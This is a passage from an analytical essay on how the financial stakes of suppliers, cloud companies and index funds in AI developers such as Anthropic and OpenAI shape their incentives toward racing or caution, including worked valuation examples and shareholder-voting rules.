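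A supplier can profit from a race that makes every developer poorer. In the earlier example of a race for a $1 trillion prize, each of the two developers fell in value from $500 billion to $450 billion when both cut safety. Suppose each also spends an extra $100 billion on computing to keep up, and both buy it from one supplier with a 30 percent profit margin. The developers' owners lose $300 billion between them, while the supplier earns $60 billion. If the supplier also owns 5 percent of each developer, it loses $15 billion on its shares but is still $45 billion better off. It would be worse off only if it owned more than 20 percent of each.

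Nvidia resembles this supplier most closely. It sells chips to most of the leading developers, and its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic are far below 20 percent.

### Amazon's shares and its computing profit

Amazon has a much larger stake in Anthropic, so the balance between the value of its shares and its sales to Anthropic is different. At the offering price of $83, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus as quoted by Lichtenberg.

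Neither company publishes the profit margin on this contract. A margin of 30 percent is a reasonable assumption, since Amazon's cloud business as a whole has earned close to that in recent years. At that margin, if Anthropic spends the minimum in equal amounts over ten years, Amazon earns $3.3 billion a year, or $33 billion in total. To an investor who wants a 10 percent annual return, that profit is worth about $20 billion today.

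Amazon's shares in Anthropic are therefore worth about eight times as much as its profit on Anthropic's committed spending. Even at double the assumed margin, they would be worth about four times as much. At a 30 percent margin, Anthropic would have to spend about $870 billion with Amazon over the decade for Amazon's computing profit to equal the value of its shares.

This comparison leaves out the convertible notes that Amazon has not yet exchanged for shares, which would add another $128 billion at the offering price. They convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on when Amazon made the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). For now, Amazon gains and loses on the notes much as it does on ordinary shares. It can ask for its money back if the shares do badly, which in principle gives the notes a convex payoff, but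 the share price would have to fall by at least 94 percent from $83 before repayment was worth more than conversion.

A 13 percent fall in the value of Amazon's shares in Anthropic would offset all of its profit on the committed spending. Amazon therefore has good reason to fear an accident that would ruin Anthropic. It has less reason than Nvidia to welcome a race that raises computing sales but makes the developers less valuable.

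Broadcom, which designs AI chips, is in the opposite position. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom at $161.2 billion. At a 30 percent margin, those leases would earn Broadcom $48 billion before discounting. Broadcom was also one of seven suppliers that together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in the private sale that accompanied the listing. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, so Broadcom and the other four bought only $6 billion between them.

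### Bills that a pause would not reduce

Anthropic has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by May 2033, in addition to its commitment to Amazon. The three minimums average roughly $34 billion a year, about half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Actual payments will be uneven because Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver capacity, as Sean notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

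Minimum payments affect developers and their cloud suppliers differently. If Anthropic had no such commitments, it could save up to $9.7 billion, at its early 2026 spending rate, by not developing new models for six months. With its commitments, it would still owe the three cloud companies an average of $17 billion over that period. It could use the idle chips to serve more customers or do safety research, but neither would necessarily cover these payments. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly in order to generate the cash flows necessary" for its commitments.

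The cloud companies would still collect their minimum payments from Anthropic during a short pause, so they could be less opposed to it than a supplier that charged only for use. But a long pause could leave Anthropic unable to pay, and the suppliers would lose any additional orders they might have won.

Some suppliers have also offered Anthropic money on terms that reward growth. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes an agreement with Google for up to $20 billion of further financing until December 2030. Google can defer part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets, though Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets before. The amount falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the public offering, which it has since done. Amazon offered up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps that depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic adds under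 their commercial agreements.

As Zinner describes them, neither arrangement makes any funding depend on a safety test. A developer that delayed a model to make it safer could miss a revenue target and have to wait for Google's money. But since its listing, Anthropic has had enough other cash that waiting for Google's money would probably matter little.

SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, also sells computing power to Anthropic. Zinner reports that Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by 2029, paying $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates that the contracts' yearly value equals 63 percent of SpaceX's revenue. Musk therefore has a reason to want Anthropic to keep spending, even while xAI competes with it. After early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX relies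 heavily on income that isn't secure.

### Selling a rival's models

Customers can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep a fee. Sales through these cloud marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

Anthropic paid sales partners $2.7 billion more in fees in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites. If marketplaces had the same 44 percent share in those six months, they sold about $7.2 billion of Claude, so the fees may have taken more than a third of the price. At that fee rate and the third-quarter rate of sales, the three cloud companies would receive around $10 billion a year. They would make about the same amount in profit on Anthropic's minimum computing payments at a 30 percent margin.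 The comparison is rough because some of the fees may have gone to other partners or paid for services that cost the cloud companies money to provide.

When Anthropic sells through a cloud company's marketplace, it counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Its revenue therefore includes money that the cloud companies keep.

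A cloud company that collects a fee on models sold through its marketplace earns more if a model comes out sooner, but it also has to deal with the consequences if the model harms its customers. If the company sells several developers' models, it can give up one unsafe release more easily than the developer can, because some customers will buy another model from the same marketplace.

The effect on the investor's own AI products is harder to predict. When a bank chooses Claude over Gemini, Google loses a sale but gains on its Anthropic shares and perhaps from selling Anthropic more computing. Google also cannot use chips for Gemini while it is renting them to Anthropic. Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies might prioritize their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". The cloud companies can also see some of Anthropic's prices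 and commercial terms, which could help them sell their own models.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its three cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Many of the risks that companies list in a prospectus never occur, but American regulators had already raised some of the same concerns about these partnerships.

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC staff report, published a year later, found that the cloud companies had obtained shares and claims on revenue, along with varying rights to be consulted, to control some decisions or to be the exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

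The staff feared that these deals could make computing power and engineers harder for other startups to find, and make it expensive for OpenAI or Anthropic to switch suppliers. The investors could also learn sensitive technical and business information. The report did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law, and it was about competition, not safety. But consultation rights matter for both, since they may let an investor influence a developer without a vote.

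In November 2026, Khan told Axios that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about. Khan started the inquiry, so this comment does not independently confirm its findings. Anthropic has also become less dependent on any one supplier since then. It now uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and all three large cloud companies sell its models.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia at OpenAI

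OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement as part of OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft kept a share of OpenAI's revenue and the right to use its models and products until 2032. When Amazon's investment in OpenAI became public in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said their partnership had not changed, according to GeekWire.

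At a 30 percent margin, the $250 billion would earn Microsoft $75 billion before discounting, while its stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $200 billion at the February valuation. Selling computing is therefore a larger part of Microsoft's return from OpenAI than of Amazon's return from Anthropic. Microsoft can also build products on OpenAI's models, so it benefits when those models improve, even when they compete with its own models.

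Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI is more clearly a way to win business. OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) describes Amazon as exchanging capital for computing demand and cloud growth.

According to the Amazon disclosure quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), Amazon had to pay the last $35 billion only once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed in the United States, whichever happened first. Amazon could also choose to buy the remaining shares at any time. GeekWire reported that Amazon blacked out the definition of the milestone event in the published contract.

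The Information had reported that the conditions might include reaching AGI, but the published filing does not show whether the milestone was based on AI capability, revenue or something else. Mentat, an anonymously written website, quotes Altman as denying that the deal had an AGI trigger.

Amazon finished paying by July 31, although OpenAI had not gone public. TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* gives the later installments as $13.7 billion and $21.3 billion. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon did not explain why it had paid. OpenAI may have reached the secret milestone, or Amazon may have decided to invest early. If the milestone was technical, Amazon's promise to invest $35 billion once OpenAI reached it would have rewarded speed far more directly than an ordinary share purchase does.

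Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI tied investment even more closely to computing. In September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, it committed $30 billion instead.

### Circular financing

Nvidia's original plan is an example of circular financing, in which a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends on the supplier's products. The arrangement can make a supplier willing to pay more for a developer's shares than other investors would.

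Suppose a chip company buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends the money on chips that cost the company $3 billion to make. The chip company gets its $10 billion back, so the shares have effectively cost it $3 billion. If the shares fall to 30 percent of their purchase price, the chip company breaks even, while a pension fund that bought shares in the same round loses 70 percent of its investment.

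A developer with such a supplier can therefore raise money for training at a valuation that cautious investors would refuse. But if chips are scarce and another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same ones, the supplier has given up $10 billion for its shares in the developer, just like the pension fund. Circular financing therefore speeds up a race most when suppliers have more capacity than cash customers want.

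Broadcom lends to Anthropic in a similar way. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent on its equipment. The interest rate is normally 9 percent a year, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it, so a $1 billion note would grow to $1.56 billion after five years. Anthropic can use the chips now without paying cash, but it will need higher revenue later to repay the notes.

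Zinner explains that if some of Amazon's older loans to Anthropic mature without becoming shares, Amazon can also deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and about 80 percent came from business customers paying for what they used, so despite these arrangements its business does not consist only of circular financing. Such financing is riskier when a developer has few paying business customers, because repayment then depends on raising more money from investors.

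Suppliers' reported profits also depend on the developers' valuations. Amazon reported that its private holdings, chiefly Anthropic, gained $62.9 billion from January to September 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Such gains can be very uncertain. On September 30, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

If a developer failed, its suppliers could lose the value of their shares, the money it owed them and future sales all at once. They therefore have a reason to worry about accidents that would ruin the developer, but also to keep financing it if it falls behind, even if it is taking more risks to catch up.

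### What a disaster would cost the cloud companies

The portfolio argument applies better to the large cloud companies than to most other owners of frontier developers. Amazon sells goods, runs warehouses and rents computing power to businesses in nearly every industry. A pandemic, a long blackout or a wave of cyberattacks would damage all of those businesses.

Suppose Amazon's other businesses are worth $2 trillion, or 2 percent of the $100 trillion assumed earlier for all other companies. The risky step in the earlier example would add $50 billion to Anthropic's value, and Amazon's 14.6 percent stake would gain $7.3 billion. If the step cost other companies $200 billion and Amazon's other businesses bore a proportional share, they would lose $4 billion. Amazon would still favor the step, but it should object once the losses elsewhere exceeded $365 billion. In the earlier example, that threshold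 was about $2.5 trillion for SoftBank and $50 billion for an index fund.

Computing sales raise Amazon's threshold. If the step also led Anthropic to buy another $20 billion of computing from Amazon, a 30 percent margin would add $6 billion to Amazon's gain. Amazon should then object only to losses above $665 billion. But an attack on cloud data centers could hurt Amazon far more than the average company. If Amazon suffered twice as much as average, its threshold would halve.

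Nvidia's exposure is narrower because most of its revenue comes from AI chips. It could lose much of its business if a disaster led governments to restrict AI training, while damage to farms or factories would affect it less directly. Nvidia therefore has more reason to fear an accident that would turn the public against AI than an equally harmful one that nobody could trace to a model.

### Using computing power as leverage

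Training a frontier model requires an enormous number of chips, so a cloud company could, in theory, demand safety tests before supplying them. No large cloud company is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer's computing power, or threatened to, over unsafe models.

Existing contracts make such a threat expensive. Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. Refusing to deliver promised capacity would probably count as a serious breach, unless the contract allowed it on safety grounds. The supplier would lose the payments, and Anthropic could take its business elsewhere. A supplier has more power before it signs a contract, but a developer that rejects its conditions may find another supplier that doesn't impose them. If cloud companies agreed to impose the same conditions, they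 could run into the antitrust problems that developers already face.

SpaceX will find it easier to cancel because it doesn't have to accuse Anthropic of anything. But SpaceX owns xAI and would benefit if Anthropic lost computing power, so outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to hurt a competitor.

Microsoft used its position at OpenAI when it offered to hire Altman and his colleagues in November 2023, but not to slow development.

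In June 2026, Amazon did act on a safety concern. Its researchers were testing Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 when they found a way around the safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

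The next day, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide until July 1. Anthropic said the method had exposed only "minor" security flaws that other public models could also find, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. Amazon would not confirm that it had discussed the models with officials.

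Jassy's warning put a lot of Amazon's money at risk. Amazon had valued its Anthropic stake at about $74 billion in an April filing, as Fortune (2026) reported, and investors had since more than doubled Anthropic's valuation. Amazon also earned fees from selling Claude. Amazon's motives may have been mixed, since it sells competing models and works for the government. Jassy also may not have expected such a severe response.

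Amazon kept supplying Anthropic's computing power throughout. Amazon's non-voting shares gave it no power to restrict who used the models, but the government could do so, and Amazon's warning therefore led to their withdrawal within two days.

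## What index funds own indirectly, and what they would want

An S&P 500 index fund holds about 500 of the largest American companies, including Amazon and Alphabet. Those two companies own parts of Anthropic, so anyone with money in such a fund had a small interest in Anthropic before it listed. The fund's look-through stake is the fraction of the parent company it owns multiplied by the fraction of the developer the parent owns.

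Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street are the three largest index fund managers, and researchers often call them the Big Three. According to the data service Simply Wall St, they held 7.9, 6.7 and 3.4 percent of Alphabet in the first half of 2026, or 18 percent together. They also held 18.3 percent of Amazon's roughly 10.8 billion shares. Blarkad's *AMAZON COM INC*, a compilation of regulatory filings, lists 845 million shares for Vanguard and 737 million for BlackRock, and figures from HoldingsIntel, a similar service, imply about 391 million for State Street.

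| Developer | Parent company | Parent's stake | Big Three's share of parent | Look-through stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% | 18.3% | 2.7% |
| Anthropic | Alphabet | 13.4% | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | about 23% | about 18%* | about 4.1% |
| OpenAI | Amazon | about 6% | 18.3% | about 1.1% |
| SpaceX | Alphabet | about 6% | 18.0% | about 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 100% | 18.0% | 18.0% |

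The asterisk marks an assumption that the Big Three's share of Microsoft is close to their share of Amazon and Alphabet. This should hold because index funds that weight companies by market value own nearly the same fraction of each. The holdings include some of the Big Three's actively managed funds and leave out other firms' index funds.

The Big Three's clients therefore owned about 5.1 percent of Anthropic through Amazon and Alphabet, a stake worth $56 billion at the offering price. Menlo, Lightspeed and Bessemer together held only slightly more. The Big Three's clients also indirectly owned 5.2 percent of OpenAI and a much larger part of Google DeepMind.

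### Value without a vote

BlackRock's clients indirectly own about 1.9 percent of Anthropic, slightly more than each co-founder does. That figure excludes any Anthropic shares BlackRock's funds have bought since the listing. Each co-founder has one of seven votes on how to use the share that controls Anthropic, while BlackRock's indirect stake gives it no vote at Anthropic. BlackRock can vote its Amazon shares and talk to Amazon's directors, but Amazon decides what to do with its stake in Anthropic. If that stake carried ordinary votes, Amazon's managers would cast them.

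Amazon's interests also differ from those of the funds that own it. In the earlier example, a risky step added $50 billion to Anthropic's value, and Amazon had no financial reason to object until the step cost other companies $365 billion. An S&P 500 fund that owns 1 percent of every company in the index indirectly owns 0.28 percent of Anthropic, because Amazon and Alphabet together own 28 percent. The fund would gain $140 million from the step, so it should object if the step would cost the other companies in the index more than $14 billion.

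A fund that also owned 1 percent of Anthropic would object only if the losses reached $50 billion. Index investors who hold Anthropic only through its corporate shareholders have more reason to oppose a risky step, because they bear their full share of the damage but receive little of the gain.

### When half the index profits from AI

That calculation leaves out the companies that sell chips, electricity and data center equipment to developers. An index fund owns its full share of most of these companies, and they can profit from a race between developers no matter which one wins.

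AI-related companies now make up a large part of the American stock market. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 of them, which made up 48.68 percent of the index's value in October. The list, based on a classification by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan, has 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Many of them also have large businesses that do not depend on AI, so this figure overstates how much of the index's value comes from AI.

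Suppose AI-linked companies make up a fraction *w* of a portfolio. Racing raises their value by a fraction *g* and lowers the value of everything else by a fraction *h*. The portfolio changes by

*wg* − (1 − *w*)*h*,

so its owner breaks even when *h* equals *gw*/(1 − *w*). If racing raises the value of AI-linked companies by 10 percent, the break-even losses are:

| AI-linked share of the portfolio | Loss elsewhere that cancels the gain |
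|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 3.3% |
| 48.68% | 9.5% |
| 65% | 18.6% |

A fund that holds every company in proportion to its market value still has a financial reason to object whenever total losses exceed total gains. But as AI companies become a larger share of the fund, a 10 percent rise in their shares adds more dollars, and the fund has less money in other companies to lose.

Many large investors own much more than American shares. A pension fund with 40 percent of its money in the S&P 500 and the rest in assets unconnected to AI would have an AI weight of about 19 percent and a break-even loss of 2.4 percent. A true universal owner therefore has more reason to fear racing than an investor with everything in the S&P 500.

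As in the earlier sums, *g* counts only new value, not business that one AI-linked company takes from another.

Having a large share of a portfolio in AI companies can also make an owner more cautious, because the owner loses more if AI shares fall. If an accident led governments to restrict AI and halved the value of the 41 companies, the index would lose 24 percent even if no other company's shares fell. The Business Times' *US tech stocks' market dominance presents new risks* (2026) reports that technology's share of the S&P 500 is well above its level in the dot-com bubble and that investors are wary of an AI setback.

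### What a cautious year would cost

Racing should be compared with developing AI more carefully, not with having no AI. A careful developer may eventually earn much the same profits, but later, and the financial cost of that delay can be estimated.

Suppose a fund has $1 trillion in the S&P 500, including $487 billion in AI-linked companies, and a third of those companies' value comes from future AI profits. If every developer spent an extra year on safety, those profits would arrive a year later. If the fund wants a 7 percent annual return, the delay would cost it about $10.6 billion.

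Some harms are too small to justify that cost. If the extra year prevented frauds and hacks that would certainly have cost companies outside AI 1 percent of their value, the fund would save $5.1 billion. A fully diversified owner would still want developers to race, even if the same frauds also took $1 trillion from households, because the fund owns only companies.

For larger disasters, the answer depends on how much safer the extra year would make the world:

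| What happens in the disaster | Fund's loss | Fall in probability that justifies the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outside AI lose 30% of their value | $154 billion | 6.9 percentage points |
| All companies lose 30% of their value | $300 billion | 3.5 percentage points |
| The whole portfolio becomes worthless | $1 trillion | 1.1 percentage points |

In the first two rows, diversification can change what an owner wants, as it can at a very large bank. Gordon's example is Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose failure in 2008 caused diversified investors massive losses on their other holdings. AI could have the same effect if it caused a severe pandemic or a long blackout.

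The last row is closer to what Gordon, following central bank researchers, calls a "Green Swan", a climate catastrophe that would devastate the whole economy. Even a board that cared only about its own company might act to prevent one, because the company would be ruined too. Diversification therefore adds less to the case for caution here, as with human extinction.

The reduction in catastrophe risk that would justify a delay for an index fund is small enough to be plausible. Amodei put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. If waiting an extra year removed a tenth of that risk, the probability would fall by 1 to 2.5 points, which is roughly enough or more than enough to justify the wait if the catastrophe would destroy the fund's whole portfolio. Someone who put the chance at 1 percent would want developers to keep going, because the same year would cut the probability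 by only 0.1 points.

All these thresholds depend on the assumed cost of delay. If the AI-linked companies' value came entirely from future AI profits, the cost of the extra year and each required fall in probability would triple. Premise 4 may therefore hold for large disasters, but it fails for many smaller harms that society would still want to prevent.

### Why index funds may do little even about climate change

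Scholars have examined the same question much more closely for oil companies. In one calculation, Condon estimated that BlackRock could gain a net $3.4 billion by forcing Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 percent. Its shares in the two companies would lose $6.3 billion in value, but lower climate damage would be worth $9.7 billion to the rest of its holdings.

Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, doubted that index funds could or would do much of this. Most of the world's companies are private or have a powerful owner. Tallarita examined 253 coal, oil and gas companies in a global stock index. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, companies in which insiders owned more than 20 percent made up 94 percent of the group's value. Index funds' influence is at least as limited at frontier developers, several of which are private or under their founders' control.

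Index funds also bear only part of the damage from climate change. They own large companies, which can often adapt by moving production or cooling their buildings, while small farmers and households cannot. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 percent of the world's people, but Tallarita calculates that they provide only 8 percent of the revenue of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. An AI-caused pandemic that killed mostly people in poor countries could likewise do limited damage to an American retirement portfolio.

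Investors also give little weight to the distant future. Tallarita considers a fund that owns 1 percent of the economy and could help prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2100. In 2023 it would have paid at most $55 million to help if it discounted the future at 7 percent a year, roughly the stock market's rate. At 2 percent, a rate that many climate economists accept, it would have paid up to about $2.2 billion.

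This objection is weaker for AI if the danger is near. At a 7 percent discount rate, a loss ten years away counts for 51 percent of its full value, compared with about half of 1 percent for the loss in 2100. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade can therefore accept Tallarita's point about climate change and still think index funds have reason to care about AI.

Tallarita's most distinctive objection is that one manager runs many funds whose interests conflict. The article simulates an emissions cut that costs oil companies $1 trillion and benefits all other companies by $1.2 trillion. State Street's S&P 500 fund gains $2.6 billion, but its much smaller energy fund loses $4.2 billion. The law requires State Street to serve each fund's investors, so it cannot impose losses on one fund's investors to benefit another's.

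A manager that runs both an S&P 500 fund and a technology fund would face the same conflict over AI. The broad fund might also be less willing to press for caution, because AI-linked companies now make up almost half of the index. By contrast, oil companies made up less than 3 percent of State Street's S&P 500 fund in the simulation, so nearly all of that fund gained from the emissions cut.

Tallarita assumes that managers serve their clients faithfully, so the article may even be too optimistic about index funds. Tallarita also warns that relying on these funds could weaken public support for regulation. In response to an early draft, the columnist Matt Levine said that BlackRock would probably do something about climate change even if governments did not. Tallarita agreed that governments had been slow, but answered that their failure does not make index funds more effective.

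Frederick Alexander of The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that represents diversified investors' interests, makes the stronger claim that investors may have a legal duty to consider the damage companies do to each other (ECGI, *Shareholder voting must account for systemic risk*). This supports looking at the whole portfolio, but an investor who did so could still decide that faster AI was worth the damage.

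Other critics, Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, argue that corporate law expects directors to focus on their own company. Gordon replies that courts already let directors favor some shareholders' wider interests. In a 1971 case, Sinclair Oil had made a subsidiary pay such large dividends that the subsidiary lacked cash to grow, and Sinclair used its share elsewhere. Delaware's Supreme Court did not treat the dividends as self-dealing, because the subsidiary's other shareholders received their share too. Gordon suggests that if directors may accommodate a controlling owner, they should also be allowed to accommodate a diversified majority.

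That reasoning helps universal owners at a company where they hold most of the votes, but at Anthropic or Meta it would protect directors who accommodated the founders.

Gordon concedes Kahan and Rock's point that if Exxon produced less oil, a state-owned company such as Saudi Arabia's Aramco could produce more. Index funds would then lose money on Exxon without slowing climate change. Delaying Gemini alone would have the same problem. The funds would have a much better reason to demand caution if the same rule bound every developer.

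### Evidence from carbon emissions

*The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the largest index managers, the Big Three, change what companies do. An earlier version (Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues, 2020) compares their holdings in each company with the company's emissions the following year, using 42,193 annual observations of companies in 24 countries between 2005 and 2018.

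The researchers also collected the managers' records of calls and meetings. In the year to June 2019, BlackRock spoke or met with 1,458 companies, about 9 percent of those it owned. The Big Three were more likely to contact large companies, heavy emitters and companies in which they held larger stakes.

Among the large companies in the MSCI World index, a typical rise in the Big Three's ownership, about 2 percentage points, went with emissions about 2 percent lower. The link appeared only once the Big Three owned more than about 3 or 4 percent of a company. It was strongest in the later years, when the Big Three had publicly committed to act on climate change. Among companies outside the index, there was no significant link.

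These patterns do not prove that the Big Three caused the cuts, because a company might attract index money and reduce its emissions for some other reason. To better isolate the cause, Ormazabal and colleagues used the cutoff between two American stock indexes. The Russell 1000 contains the 1,000 largest companies, and the Russell 2000 contains the next 2,000. A company that just misses the Russell 1000 becomes one of the largest in the Russell 2000, so funds that track the Russell 2000 buy a lot of its stock.

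Near the boundary between the Russell 1000 and the Russell 2000, small movements in share prices largely determine which index a company joins. Companies just inside the Russell 2000 had almost 1 percentage point more Big Three ownership than those just outside it, and each extra point was associated with about 7 percent lower emissions.

Per point of ownership, that effect is about seven times as large as the 2 percent estimate. The researchers suggest that medium-sized American companies may be easier to influence, but acknowledge that estimation error could explain part of the gap. They say their evidence is not enough to show that the Big Three caused lower emissions.

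The study gives some support to premise 3, that diversified investors can influence companies, but it provides little evidence about premise 4. The researchers did not test whether the lower emissions made shareholders richer, and the managers may have acted to please environmentally minded clients. Carbon emissions are also easier to monitor than racing. An index manager can compare a company's emissions from one year to the next, but has no annual figure for how much safety work a developer skipped.

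### Where the missing votes matter

If universal owners would favor fast development, the portfolio argument fails even without concentrated ownership. Giving universal owners control of Anthropic or Meta would not slow either company and might speed it up, since diversified owners often accept more risk at any one company.

If universal owners would prefer caution, their lack of votes matters a great deal, though more at Alphabet than at Anthropic. Page and Brin own about 9 percent of Alphabet, and the Big Three index managers own about twice that. With one vote per share, the Big Three could outvote the founders and decide a close vote on Gemini. They would have less influence at Anthropic under the same rule. Even if Amazon and Google let their own shareholders direct their Anthropic votes, the Big Three would have about 5 percent of the votes through their indirect stake, compared with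 13 percent for the co-founders.

The Big Three can influence Amazon more easily than companies whose founders hold extra votes. All Amazon shares carry equal votes, according to its proxy statement (Amazon 2026), and the Big Three have more than twice as many votes as Jeff Bezos, who owns about 8 percent of the company. They could press Amazon to make safety a condition of its future investments in Anthropic. Their votes on AI proposals at companies like Amazon are therefore better evidence of what they want than their silence at Anthropic, where they have had little chance to vote.

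## Shareholder resolutions on AI at the listed technology companies

A shareholder resolution, also called a proposal, is a request that shareholders put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. In 2026, shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta voted on ten resolutions about AI, on subjects such as training data, misinformation and electricity use. All ten failed, and none was a request for a company to develop AI more slowly.

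### How a resolution reaches the ballot

Before its annual meeting, a company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which describes the items to be voted on and lets them vote without attending. Under Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), shareholders above a minimum holding can require the company to include a proposal in this statement, as Ballotpedia explains. The minimum is $2,000 of stock held for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. A small religious order can therefore have its proposal voted on by large shareholders such as BlackRock and Vanguard.

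Even a majority vote usually does not bind the company. State law generally lets directors run the company, so most filers make a request, typically for a report, which the board may refuse. Directors who ignore a majority risk losing votes at the next election, but that threat is weak where founders hold most of the votes.

A company can exclude a shareholder proposal for several reasons, including that it concerns ordinary business, micromanages the company or repeats an unpopular earlier proposal. The ordinary business rule is a particular obstacle for shareholders worried about AI companies racing each other, because when to release a product is a routine management decision. A proposal asking Alphabet to delay a Gemini model would probably be excluded, while one asking for a report on the risks of rapid release would have a better chance of reaching a vote.

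### The SEC stops refereeing

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter, an assurance that the staff would not recommend enforcement against it. In November 2025 the staff stopped ruling on nearly all such requests. A&O Shearman reports that the staff blamed a backlog from that autumn's government shutdown. A company excluding a proposal still had to notify the SEC and the shareholder who submitted it at least 80 days before filing its final proxy statement, according to Baker Botts.

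On August 14, 2026, SEC staff stopped responding altogether to companies' no-action requests under Rule 14a-8, as Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026) describes. A month later, the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. In its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority and that shareholder proposals should be left to state law and companies' governing documents. Microsoft has agreed to preserve proposal rights through 2027 anyway, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

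The SEC's staff has stopped judging whether companies may exclude shareholder proposals, and this has already made a difference at Amazon. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting, reports that Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025. The staff agreed on five, filers withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. Alphabet sought one exclusion in each year, while Meta's attempts fell from two to none.

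Shareholders can still sue over an exclusion. *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following The SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (Davis, 2026) reports that more have done so since SEC staff withdrew. Shareholders can also vote against directors. Some Amazon investors campaigned against members of the committee they held responsible for the exclusions, but all 11 nominees won, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026).

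### How founders' votes hide outside support

Suppose insiders cast 55 percent of the votes on a proposal, all against it, and the company reports 18 percent in favor. Outside shareholders cast the other 45 percent, so 40 percent of their votes (18 of 45) were in favor.

Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports 494 million votes for a shareholder resolution requesting a report on the data Meta uses to train AI and 4,481 million against, so 9.9 percent were in favor. The 343 million Class B shares at the meeting, nearly all Zuckerberg's, carried ten votes each. If all 3,429 million of those votes were against, outside shareholders cast 494 million votes for and 1,052 million against, which is 32 percent in favor.

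At Alphabet, the estimate of outside support depends on who counts as an insider. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) assumes that every Class B vote went against a similar proposal about training data, and estimates outside support at 38 percent. But Page and Brin do not own all the Class B shares, and excluding only their votes gives an estimate of 31 percent.
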